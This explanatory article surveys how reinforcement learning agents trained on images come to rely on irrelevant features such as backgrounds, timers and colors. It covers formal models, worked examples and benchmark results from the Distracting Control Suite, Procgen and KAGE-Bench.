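# Spurious visual features and distractor sensitivity in reinforcement learning agents

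## What an irrelevant visual feature is, and the two ways it harms an agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. When its input is a camera image or a game screen, most of the pixels usually show things that are irrelevant to the task, such as a wall, the sky, a score counter, or a person walking past. An agent can still come to depend on these pixels, and it may then fail when they change, even though the task is the same.

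One example is the walker, a two-legged figure in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks that many researchers use to compare algorithms. In the standing task, the figure earns reward for staying upright, up to 1,000 per episode. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, trained agents in one fixed scene and then tested them with natural videos in place of the sky. The body, physics and reward stayed the same. A common algorithm trained on randomly cropped images averaged 745 in the altered scene, with a standard deviation of 146 over five training runs. Their own method averaged 955 with the same kind of video, so the images still contained everything needed for the task. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, reported that a plainer version of the common algorithm scored 484 with video behind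 the walker, and 212 once they had also removed the floor and the walker's shadow.

### How an agent learns from images

At each time step the agent receives an observation, here an image or a short stack of consecutive images, and picks an action, such as the torques at the walker's joints. The environment answers with a reward and the next observation. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Training aims for a high expected return, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ just below 1, so the quantity to maximize is

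E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The policy maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value function estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from a given situation, and the policy improves by shifting toward actions with higher estimated value. Both usually take their input from an encoder, a neural network that compresses the image into a short vector of perhaps fifty numbers. The policy can use only the information the encoder keeps, and any of that information can influence the action, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

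Most experiments in this field build on one of two algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and reuses it to train a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), with a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from episodes the current policy has just produced, and limits how far each update can change that policy.

### Task state and noise

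We need to define "irrelevant" before we can test for it. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) filmed a real robot arm in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. The agent could move the arm forward, backward, left or right between nine positions. The television picture changed from moment to moment in an ordered sequence that the arm did not affect.

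Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave this kind of situation its standard formal model, the exogenous block Markov decision process, or exogenous block MDP. (A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) The world's condition has two parts, a task state s and a noise state ξ. For the arm, s is its position and ξ is whatever the television, the lights and the toys are doing. The two parts change separately:

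p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

The action a appears only in the first factor. A rendering process q then produces the image x from s and ξ. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, also specify that the reward R(s, a) does not depend on ξ.

The word "block" stands for one more assumption, that no image can arise from two different pairs of s and ξ. Each image therefore determines both, so there is an ideal encoder φ* that maps any image to its task state. φ* gives the same output for all images of the arm in the same position, whatever is on television, and different outputs for different positions. If the television loops through 1,000 frames, the scene has 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 combinations of arm position and frame, but an agent needs to tell apart only the nine positions. Efroni and colleagues also designed an algorithm that provably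 recovers s under further conditions.

Lamb and colleagues reserve "exogenous" for things that can never interact with the agent, a strict definition that classifies some objects counterintuitively. A television within the arm's reach is not exogenous, because the arm could knock it over. An obstacle that the arm cannot move also belongs to the task state, since it limits where the arm can go. So does a target disc that an operator has placed on the table, because the reward depends on where it lies, even if the arm has no influence on it.

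The walker's shadow depends on its posture, so it carries information about s and is not part of ξ. The floor also carries information about s, because the camera follows the walker and the ground moving past shows the walker's speed. A test that deletes the floor and shadow therefore changes the rendering process q, not only the noise, and removes information an agent could legitimately have used. This is a reason to interpret the fall from 484 to 212 with some care.

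The block assumption is an idealization. A single frame shows where a limb is but not how fast it is moving, so experimenters stack frames. Hansen and Wang use three on the DeepMind Control tasks. If a passer-by steps between the camera and the arm, no encoder can recover the arm's position from that image.

### Distractors and spurious features

A distractor is anything in the observation that varies but has no bearing on the task. For a robot arm, a television showing a live broadcast is a distractor because its picture is unrelated to the arm's position or performance. A spurious feature is one that the agent relies on because it correlates with reward or correct actions during training, even though it is not a reason for them.

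The same television can become the second kind of thing without any change to the physics. Suppose it plays a recorded clip that restarts at the beginning of every episode, and a trained arm takes about twenty steps to reach its target and earns reward at each step afterwards. The clip still runs by its own rule, and the reward still depends on s alone. But in the training data, the first twenty or so frames appear with no reward and the later frames with steady reward, so an agent can predict reward quite well from the frame number alone, as it could from a timer on a game screen.

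This correlation is consistent with the exogenous block MDP. Efroni and colleagues proved that the task state and the noise stay decoupled over time if they start out independent and the policy does not respond to the noise. Under those conditions, the frame at any given step gives no information about the arm's position at that step. Pooling the steps of all episodes into one training set introduces the correlation, because position and frame both depend on how much time has passed. The correlation can also arise when one of the theorem's conditions fails. If an operator tends to place the target on the left while a certain program is on, the task state and the noise do not start out independent. Once the policy starts responding to the picture, the arm's position depends on the picture.

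The definition requires both correlation and an agent that relies on the feature. The walker shows that an agent can be sensitive to a feature without any correlation, since its sky was the same in every training image and a constant cannot correlate with anything. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that in the unmodified DeepMind tasks, every change in the image comes from a change in the task state. An encoder that reacts to movement anywhere in the image does no harm in those tasks, but it harms the agent once something irrelevant starts to move.

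Some spurious features also fall outside the formal model. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, which the agent hits, so the agent's actions affect the paddle. The paddle is therefore not noise in the strict sense, but an agent can still rely on it for the wrong reasons.

### Failing to learn and failing to transfer

Irrelevant features harm an agent in two ways. The agent may fail to learn the task while distractors are present, or it may learn the task well and then fail when the irrelevant part of the image changes.

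Stone and colleagues measured both harms. They extended the DeepMind tasks with random video backgrounds, object colors and camera positions, each on an adjustable scale. To test transfer, they trained agents on the clean tasks and blended a video into the original sky at test time. The best methods lost half of their score before the video made up a tenth of the blend. When colors changed instead, the same agents lost half of their score only at about 0.6 of the full range.

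To test the effect on learning, the researchers trained and tested agents with all three kinds of distraction. SAC with random cropping had scored 762 on the clean walking task. It scored 249 when the distractions were moving, with camera and color variation at a tenth of their range and four background videos. At a fifth of the range, with eight videos, it scored 31. The first two averages are rough (standard errors of 184 and 138 over five runs), but at the last score, the agent almost certainly had not learned to walk. Across all six tasks in that harder setting, the methods barely beat a control agent whose camera pointed away from the scene.

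Later evidence suggests that a background video alone does much less harm to learning. Luo and colleagues trained seven methods on 14 image-based tasks and found that grayscale video backgrounds were not significantly harder than a clean background for methods including plain SAC. The hardest background was independent random noise in every pixel. They trained for about two million steps, compared with 500,000 for Stone and colleagues, and did not vary the camera or colors. Stone and colleagues had found that combined distractions reduced performance by more than the product of their separate effects. Learning failure therefore seems to depend heavily on how many things vary at once and how long the agent trains.

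Reducing one harm can also increase the other. As Stone and colleagues added background videos to the training set, scores on those videos fell, while scores on new videos rose and then leveled off.

### Which test shows which failure

An in-distribution test draws its distractors from the same source as training, while an out-of-distribution test uses a different source. Luo and colleagues express this distinction in terms of the exogenous block MDP. The task's starting states, dynamics p(s′ | s, a) and reward R stay fixed in both tests, and only the out-of-distribution test changes how the noise starts or evolves. In the arm example, the television stays on the training channel for the in-distribution test and switches to another channel for the out-of-distribution test.

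Learning failure is a low return on the in-distribution test compared with an agent trained and tested on clean images. Without that comparison, the low return could just mean that the algorithm is weak. Transfer failure is a drop from a good in-distribution score to a lower score on the out-of-distribution test. Researchers usually measure it with the generalization gap, which is performance under training conditions minus performance under changed ones.

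The gap is misleading on its own. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a box, then tested it in five scenes with different background colors and table textures. The table shows three of the agents they tested: plain SAC; DrQ, which adds random image shifts to SAC; and SMG, their method, which models foreground and background separately. The gaps and the averages over the changed scenes are calculated from their results. Returns on this task do not run from 0 to 1,000.

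| Agent | Return in the training scene | Average return in five changed scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 31 | −35 | 66 |
| DrQ | 233 | 11 | 222 |
| SMG | 237 | 233 | 4 |

Plain SAC's performance dropped far less than DrQ's, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because SAC had hardly learned the task and had little to lose. Distractors cannot explain why SAC learned so little, because the training scene contained none. DrQ is the clear case of transfer failure. It matched the best agent in training and lost nearly all of its performance when the table changed.

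When the arm fails an out-of-distribution test with unseen video, it may have relied on the old video as a cue, or its encoder may produce useless output for any unfamiliar image. Starting the old video at a random point separates these explanations. Every frame is then familiar and only its pairing with the time step has changed, so a drop in return points to a spurious feature. Under the definition of Luo and colleagues, this is still an out-of-distribution test because the starting distribution of the noise has changed. Tests with unseen video are much more common, and researchers still rely on them. For example, *Dream to Generalize* (2025) compares a newer method with older ones on the same two video settings that Hansen and Wang introduced.

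This suggests an order for diagnosing a trained agent that may be sensitive to irrelevant features. The clean, in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests come first, because they show whether there is a problem and which of the two harms it is. If the return drops, the second step is to find the feature responsible by changing one thing at a time, since a remedy aimed at the background won't fix a problem caused by an on-screen clock. The next step is to classify the failure. An arm that no longer finds the target in the new scene has a perceptual problem, whereas an arm that moves skillfully to the wrong object has learned the wrong goal, and more varied backgrounds may not help it. The last steps are to choose a remedy and then repeat all the tests with distractors that played no part in choosing it.

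## Why reward-driven training picks up irrelevant features

A reward measures how well an agent did but doesn't indicate which part of the image mattered, so training can strengthen any feature that correlates with success. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied one form of this problem, observational overfitting, in which an agent fails to transfer because it relies on irrelevant properties of the image.

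### The timer in Sonic

One example is Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game in which the character runs through a level from left to right. The benchmark has 47 training levels and 11 test levels, and the reward grows with the distance the character travels to the right. Researchers trained agents to a reward of 5,000 and made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an agent's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures.

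The timer and the clouds correlate with progress for different reasons. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves is at the same place whenever the timer shows the same time. The clouds correlate with progress because the agent's own forward movement makes them slide backward on the screen.

A saliency map is weak evidence by itself, and Song and colleagues added two experiments. They first trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, with no terrain or enemies. It still reached 5,000, so the scoreboard was enough to do well on the training levels, although this doesn't prove that an agent with the full image uses it. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured reward on the test levels. The average rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with NatureCNN, a small image network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA, a deeper one. The standard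 deviation between training runs was 40, so both gains are probably real.

Removing the timer made little difference. The agents earned a reward of 5,000 in training and little more than 1,100 in the test levels, with or without the timer. These rewards are not strictly comparable because test episodes started from various points in the levels, but the timer seems to explain only a minor part of the failure. The clouds and textures, which were still visible, and the new terrain may explain the rest.

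### Many policies fit the same levels

To study the problem without new terrain, Song and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the images. In their scheme, the observation in level θ is

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ).

Here s is the task state, f(s) is the part of the image drawn by the same rule in every level, such as the character and the monsters, and g_θ(s) is the part whose rule differs by level, such as the background. The function h combines them. Unlike the noise ξ in the exogenous block MDP, g_θ depends on the task state. The background can encode the state perfectly within one level, but the next level encodes it differently.

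The simplest case is linear. The state is a list of numbers, and the observation consists of W_c s and W_θ s, where W_c is a fixed matrix and W_θ is a random matrix for each level. Both preserve all the information in s. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation to give the action. If the best action is Ps, then every policy of the form

K = [ α P W_cᵀ , (1 − α) P W_θᵀ ]

is optimal in level θ, because the first part contributes αPs, the second contributes (1 − α)Ps, and the sum is Ps for any α. There are infinitely many such policies, and reward in that level cannot distinguish them. Only α = 1 works everywhere. In a new level W_θ is different, so the second part of the policy turns the background into an unrelated action.

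Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, does not settle on α = 1. Song and colleagues proved this for a one-step task in which the agent sees one observation, acts once and receives a penalty of ½‖s + a‖², so the best action is −s. Each update can change the weights only along directions in which the training observations vary, and this has two consequences.

If the weights start at zero, training ends at the smallest weights that fit, and these use both the shared part of the image and the background. With m training levels whose backgrounds have nothing in common (mutually orthogonal matrices), the shared part supplies m/(m + 1) of the action (half with one level, 10/11 with ten) and the backgrounds supply the rest. Starting from random weights adds a second error, because weights on directions that never vary in training keep their starting values, and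 a new background can activate them.

In their formula, adding levels reduces the first error by a much larger proportion than the second. With 10 state dimensions, 1,000 background dimensions and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the first error adds about 1.26 to the expected cost with one level and 0.05 with ten. The second adds 75 with one level and 50 with ten. For comparison, a policy that always outputs zero has a cost of 5. The second error shrinks with the square of the starting weights, so small starting weights greatly reduce it in this model.

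### A worked example of how the weight divides

An illustration with single numbers shows why the irrelevant input can get the larger share. Suppose a model must output x. Its inputs are x itself and a cue that happens to equal 3x throughout training. The output is w₁x + w₂·3x, and the error is

e = (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)x.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes w₁ in proportion to −e·x and w₂ in proportion to −e·3x. Both weights start at zero, so w₂ is always three times w₁. Training stops when the error is zero, at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The cue then contributes 0.3 · 3x = 0.9x, or 90% of the output. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would have fitted the training data equally well.

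If the cue disappears and its input becomes zero, the output falls from x to 0.1x. If the cue changes sign, the output is 0.1x − 0.9x = −0.8x, which is worse than an output of zero. The cue contributes so much because it was larger than x in training, although it was no more reliable. A cue k times as large as the true input contributes k²/(k² + 1) of the output.

Now suppose the cue is zero in a tenth of the training examples. Only the weights 1 and 0 fit all the data, and gradient descent eventually reaches them. But it first moves quickly to near the old weights of 0.1 and 0.3, then drifts toward 1 and 0 at a rate about 100 times slower. If training stops when most of the error is gone, the model still depends on the cue.

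*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a related condition for a linear classifier with two labels. If the spurious input has strength β_s and agrees with the label in a fraction α of cases, and the true input has strength β_c, the spurious one dominates learning when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

At strengths of 3 and 1, this holds when the cue agrees with the label in more than two thirds of cases, so training can favor a strong cue even if it is wrong almost a third of the time.

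### Network size

In the full, multi-step version of the linear task, Song and colleagues found that the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions. Adding layers or widening them reduced the gap. A stack of linear layers can represent only what a single matrix can, so the extra layers must have changed which of the equally good policies gradient descent found. The resulting policies had smaller weights overall.

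The pattern was less regular in nonlinear control tasks, where the benefit of width or depth depended on the task and the type of unit in the network. Results were clearer in a memorization test where agents saw only g_θ(s), so they had to learn each level's code separately to do well. NatureCNN, with 600,000 parameters, could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000 parameters, could memorize two levels but not five, and a larger IMPALA with 823,000 could not memorize even two.

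These networks differ in design as well as size, so parameter count may not be the cause. The team also trained well-known image classification networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Nearly all scored 10.0 in training. Versions of one design with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on the full range of levels, so adding layers alone did not improve that design's score.

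### What the value function needs to know

The linear agents had no value function. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that sharing an encoder with a value function can harm a policy, because estimating value requires information that the policy should ignore.

Researchers compared two levels of Ninja, a game in the Procgen benchmark, which generates its levels with a program. Both levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, and in both the agent should move right. But a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing before it. If the discount factor is 0.99, for example, the value of the opening image is about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. The screen doesn't show how long the level is, so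 an agent can predict both values correctly only by recognizing the level, perhaps from its black or blue background. If the policy shares the features used to predict value, the background can influence the agent's actions too.

Their first method, DAAC, uses one network to predict value and another for the policy. The policy network also predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior in that situation. Unlike value, the advantage should depend little on how many steps remain. Earlier experiments had suggested that the policy's own training signal is too noisy for learning good image features, so the policy network needs an extra target of this kind.

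IDAAC adds a loss that removes information about temporal order. A second network, the discriminator, receives the encoder's output for two images from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first image came earlier. Its training rewards correct answers. The encoder's training minimizes

−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D),

which is lowest at D = ½, when the discriminator can only guess. If the two images' vectors contain no clue to their order, they also contain little about how many steps remain. In a game with a visible timer, this loss would penalize encoding the timer's reading.

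Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, with ten runs. The table shows scores relative to PPO, averaged over the 16 games. PPG is an earlier algorithm that partly separates the two functions but still trains the policy network to predict value.

| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
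| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

PPG did better in training, while DAAC and IDAAC did better across all levels, which is consistent with the argument. Adding the temporal-order loss improved results by only 1.4 points, far less than the spread between runs, so nearly all of the improvement came from DAAC. In four games, DAAC also transferred better than a variant whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage and a variant that used a single network to predict both.

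As further support, they reported that agents trained on more levels, up to 10,000, predicted value less accurately but did better on new levels. This is weak evidence, because training on more levels could cause both. A more specific observation came from a single Ninja level. The value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with the time step, so its features must have contained the remaining time. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

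Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, later measured the information directly. They estimated how much the encoder's output reveals about which training level the agent is in. After they gave PPO separate networks in Procgen, this quantity was 20% lower for the policy than in the shared encoder, and 35% higher for the value function. They also proved that the generalization gap is at most

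√( 2D² · I / |L| ),

where I is the level information in the policy's features, |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible returns. The separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the improvement was not just a matter of capacity.

Their results support the central claim of Raileanu and Fergus but not every part of the remedy. Separation alone improved PPO on both training and test levels, and adding an advantage target made no noticeable difference. Separation also increased the value information in the policy's features by 37%. Value information therefore seems harmless except for the part that identifies particular levels. This would explain why PPG transfers fairly well despite training its policy network on value. It does so with large batches from many levels, which favor features that hold across all of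 them.

### Simplicity bias

Research on image classification suggests another reason. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, and often stop there. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. A network could learn the task from the photographs alone, with 95.4% accuracy. But when both halves were available, four standard networks used only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs had no effect on their answers, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

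The preference for simple features persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In a synthetic dataset, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the best decision boundary needs. They combined one simple feature, which predicted the label 95% of the time, with several complex features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy, although the same networks reached 100% without it.

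In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proposed that quickly learned features keep slower ones from developing. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero for any example that the network already classifies correctly with confidence. Once a quickly learned feature is enough to classify an example this way, that example hardly changes the weights any more. For a linear approximation of a network with two classes and two interacting features, they proved that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to the other.

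The worked example above shows a similar effect for squared error, since the growth of w₂ removes the error that would have increased w₁. But the theorem applies to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy, because value functions are usually trained on squared error, their targets move as the policy improves, and the policy determines which images appear. It is also unclear what counts as simple in a game, where reading the digits of a timer is not obviously easier than detecting a pit.

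More direct tests in reinforcement learning are rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) attributes lower scores on altered Atari games to shortcuts, but lower scores do not show that agents learned those shortcuts because they were simple. The closest test of cue strength, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), uses text. Language models learned through reinforcement learning when to call a tool, and superficial cues in the prompt correlated with the need for it. The models associated the cue with the tool more strongly as the correlation increased, and the effect largely disappeared below a correlation of about 80%. The effect also depended on how well the model could use the tool and whether the cue's meaning fitted the tool. The experiments used synthetic datasets, and the 80% figure may not carry over to images.

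### Weighing the explanations

Of these explanations, too little variety in training has the best support. It follows from the one-step proof, and it fits the results from Ninja agents trained on 10,000 levels and the benefit of diverse batches. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts that, in supervised learning, a network given more data switches from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity. The theory also allows the opposite case, in which more data lets the network pick up complex, unreliable cues.

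However, more levels help only if they break the correlation. Every Sonic level has a timer that runs while the character advances, so the timer would probably still predict progress well with ten times as many levels. A background that differs in each level is much easier to average out.

The value target explains why agents tend to learn information about time and level identity. It can't fully explain why they learn irrelevant features, because the linear policies of Song and colleagues overfitted to backgrounds without any value function.

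The features a network learns also depend on its optimizer and activation function. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimizers on digit images that contain a spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, then the dominant feature. Muon, which learns features at more even rates, did better when the pixel was bright. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, can shift a network's reliance from digits to photographs in images like those of Shah and colleagues. Both studies used supervised learning, and neither suggests a setting that is safe for every task.

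The last explanation is specific to agents that gather their own data. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed better exploration as a remedy in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves one position to the right at every step. Its position always equals the timer reading, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. If it instead stands still at random half the time, its position after 40 steps will average 20, with a standard deviation of about 3. The same timer reading now occurs with different positions, but the timer still predicts position well, so ordinary random exploration may weaken the correlation without removing it.

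Garcin and colleagues found evidence that training affects which data an agent collects. When they separated the policy and value networks, the images PPO collected contained more information about value, even though the value loss no longer trained the policy. The policy's encoder extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. The value function must have influenced the agent's behavior through the advantage estimates that guide policy updates, and this influence generally reduced performance in their experiments. They did not test whether it creates spurious features. Starting the television clip at a random point, as suggested earlier, could also help in training, because a timer that starts anywhere in a wide range loses most of its correlation with position however the agent explores.

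## Testing control agents with changed backgrounds, colors and cameras

Correlations in the training data show which irrelevant features an agent could have learned, but not how much it depends on them. To measure that, researchers change the image but not the physics or reward, and see how far performance drops. In simulated control, the historical reference point for these tests is the Distracting Control Suite, which Stone and colleagues released in 2021. Its scores come from the algorithms of that time, but newer papers on visual generalization, such as *VIGOR* (2026), still cite it.

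### The Distracting Control Suite

The suite uses six DeepMind Control tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a two-legged cheetah, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with an arm, and walking. Researchers can change the background, colors and camera separately or together.

The suite changes the background by projecting a video onto the sky. The videos come from DAVIS 2017, a dataset for research on segmenting objects in video. Each episode starts with a random video at a random frame, and the video reverses direction at either end to avoid sudden cuts. The random start makes it hard for an agent to use the video to track time, unlike the television clip that restarted with every episode. In most tasks, the suite makes the floor partly or fully transparent to show more of the video. It keeps the floor solid for the walker and the cheetah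 because the floor is relevant to those tasks.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the color and camera changes. For colors, β is the most that an object's red, green or blue value can differ from the original. For the camera, β limits the sideways angle, the height angle and the roll to 90° × β each, and lets the distance vary between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the original. At β = 0.2, the camera can be up to 18° off in each angle and between 0.9 and 1.3 times as far away. The changes stay fixed for a whole episode in the static version, while in the dynamic version the background video plays, the colors drift and the camera moves.

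In the transfer test described earlier, the best methods lost half of their score at a color scale of 0.6, a camera scale of 0.2, or a video blend below a tenth. Whether the changes were static or dynamic made no apparent difference.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because a scale of 0.2 means something different for a camera than for a color. The encoder can also ignore any background, but a new camera angle changes how the body looks, and the encoder has to recognize the same posture from that angle.

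### When several things change at once

The finding that combined distractions cost more than the product of their separate effects comes from agents trained with distractions present. On clean images, SAC with random cropping averaged 836 over the six tasks. The mildest dynamic setting has camera and color scales of 0.1 and four background videos. With only the camera moving, the agents kept 0.72 of their clean score. They kept 0.80 with only the colors changing and 0.75 with only the videos. If the three effects were independent, the agents would keep

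0.72 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.43

of the clean score, or about 361 points. They actually scored 270, which is 0.32 of the clean score, with a standard error of 31.

The combined score was below the product in all 16 comparisons, which covered four methods, two levels of difficulty, and static and dynamic changes. The difference was largest in the harder dynamic setting, where the product for the same method was 0.26 but the combined score was 0.11. A minimum score that any agent gets regardless of skill can't explain this, because it would push the combined score above the product. So an agent that copes with each change separately may still fail when they occur together. The experiment shows this only for learning with the distractions present. Stone and colleagues did not test how agents trained on clean images handle several changes at once.

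The ranking of algorithms also changed. QT-Opt, which learns a value function and searches for the action with the highest value, scored 820 on clean images when combined with random cropping, slightly less than SAC. But it beat SAC by 343 to 270 in the mild dynamic setting and by 317 to 182 in the static version. Scores on clean images are therefore not a reliable way to choose an algorithm for a cluttered scene.

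In the harder dynamic setting, the four methods with cropping averaged between 89 and 103 out of 1,000, barely more than the blind baseline, an agent whose camera faces backward.

### Changing one factor at a time

The Distracting Control Suite covers only three factors, and its simulator is too slow for large sweeps. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) is a faster and more finely adjustable test built around a simple platform game. The agent sees one image at a time and moves left, moves right or jumps. It earns 0.2 points for each unit of new ground, and loses 10 points for each jump, 0.1 for each step and another 5 for each step without horizontal movement.

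The benchmark has 34 pairs of game settings, each with one setting for training and one for testing. The two settings differ in a single visual factor. In one pair, for example, the agent trains on a black background and then plays the same game on a purple one.

A short argument shows why the whole performance gap in such a pair comes from the rendering. Let v stand for the visual settings and q_v(x | s) for the probability that the game draws image x when the task state is s. The policy π chooses an action from the image. Averaging over all the images that the game might draw for the same state gives

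π_v(a | s) = Σₓ π(a | x) · q_v(x | s),

which Cherepanov and colleagues call the induced state policy. It is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, whatever the picture happens to look like.

Suppose the agent stands in front of a ledge and has to jump. In the training colors it jumps with probability 0.95. A test filter now changes the colors at random on every frame, and the agent jumps with probability 0.9 for half of the resulting images and 0.1 for the other half. The induced policy jumps with probability 0.5. The game then unfolds exactly as it would for a player who sees the state directly and jumps half the time. Cherepanov and colleagues prove this equivalence in general, so if J is the expected return,

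J(π in v) − J(π in v′) = J(π_v) − J(π_v′).

Both policies on the right play the same game with the same rules and rewards, so the gap can't come from a harder level or a different reward. The two policies differ only because of the change from v to v′.

The proof assumes the policy acts only on the current image. An agent with memory also acts on earlier images, so the formula no longer holds. The gap must still come from the rendering, because nothing else differs between the two tests.

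A filter changes every pixel, so the gap doesn't show which part of the image the agent had used. It also doesn't show whether the encoder or the rest of the policy causes the gap. Telling these apart requires a measure of the encoder itself, such as the denoising factor (explained with the bisimulation methods). A strong filter may also destroy information that every agent needs. One of the filters adds heavy random noise to each frame, and perhaps no agent could play perfectly with it.

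### How distance can hide a failure

For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents with a small convolutional network, and the table shows the average results. "Success lost" is the drop in success rate as a share of the rate in the training setting. Filters change the whole image, for instance its brightness or hue, while lighting effects add glowing points of light. The distance losses for other characters and agent appearance are calculated from the reported averages.

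| What changes (number of pairs) | Distance lost | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (9) | 11.7% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects (3) | 20.8% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Layout: platform color (1) | 4.0% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background (10) | 30.5% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Other characters and shapes (6) | 4.0% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
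| Agent appearance (5) | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

When the platforms turned from cyan to red, the agents covered almost the same distance, but their success rate fell by nearly two thirds. This can happen because success requires covering 490 units in a 500-step episode, and an ideal run covers about 500, so an agent can waste only about ten steps. An agent that got stuck for 20 steps in every episode would cover about 480 units, 4% less than an ideal run, but would never succeed.

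Distance therefore understates the failure, but the success rate can overstate it, because an agent that arrives slightly too late counts as having failed. Many agents may have been only slightly late on the red platforms, so the 62.8% loss doesn't mean that they could no longer play there.

A bad policy can also have a high success rate. A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump succeeds in 59% of episodes. That is higher than the PPO agents' success rate in every filter test, including the one with all hues shifted by 180°, where they succeeded in 1% of episodes. But the blind policy's return is about −5,000 because it is penalized for jumping on every step, while the PPO agents averaged −856 in the hue-shift test. Success rate and return are both needed to show that the blind policy plays badly and that the PPO agents still avoid most of the penalties.

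The averages also hide large differences within a factor. In five of the ten background pairs, agents trained on plain black and lost 92% to 99% of their success. In the other five, they trained on images or several colors and lost at most 19%, so no pair was close to the average of 53.3%. (The section on data augmentation explains why varied training backgrounds reduce the gap.) Similarly, extra characters scattered through the level had almost no effect, but seven moving shapes that looked exactly like the agent reduced its success by 92%.

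The order of the factors in the table is a weak guide to other tasks because it depends on which pairs the researchers included and how strong they made each change. They also chose the pairs after a trial run with the same PPO agent. Stone and colleagues found color to be the mildest change, whereas Cherepanov and colleagues found that removing all color reduced success by 98%. These results don't contradict each other, since the tasks, the algorithms and the strength of the changes all differed. Cherepanov and colleagues also warn against reading their order as a general ranking.

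### How far the KAGE-Bench numbers reach

Plain PPO is the only algorithm with results on all 34 pairs. On eight of the hardest, Cherepanov and colleagues also trained PPO with randomly colored rectangles pasted over parts of the images. These agents mastered every training setting, and their success fell less than plain PPO's in seven of the eight tests, though it still fell 97% after the hue shift. In the eighth test, with red platforms, their success fell 96%, compared with 63% for plain PPO.

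Other remedies could not be tested because the agents never learned the game. These were PPO with randomly cropped and resized images, and CURL, DrQ and SVEA, three algorithms that reuse stored experience. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that shifting the image destroys the exact screen positions an agent needs to time its jumps. The contrast between the two augmented versions of PPO supports this. The explanation is less certain for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, because they differ from PPO in more than how they alter images.

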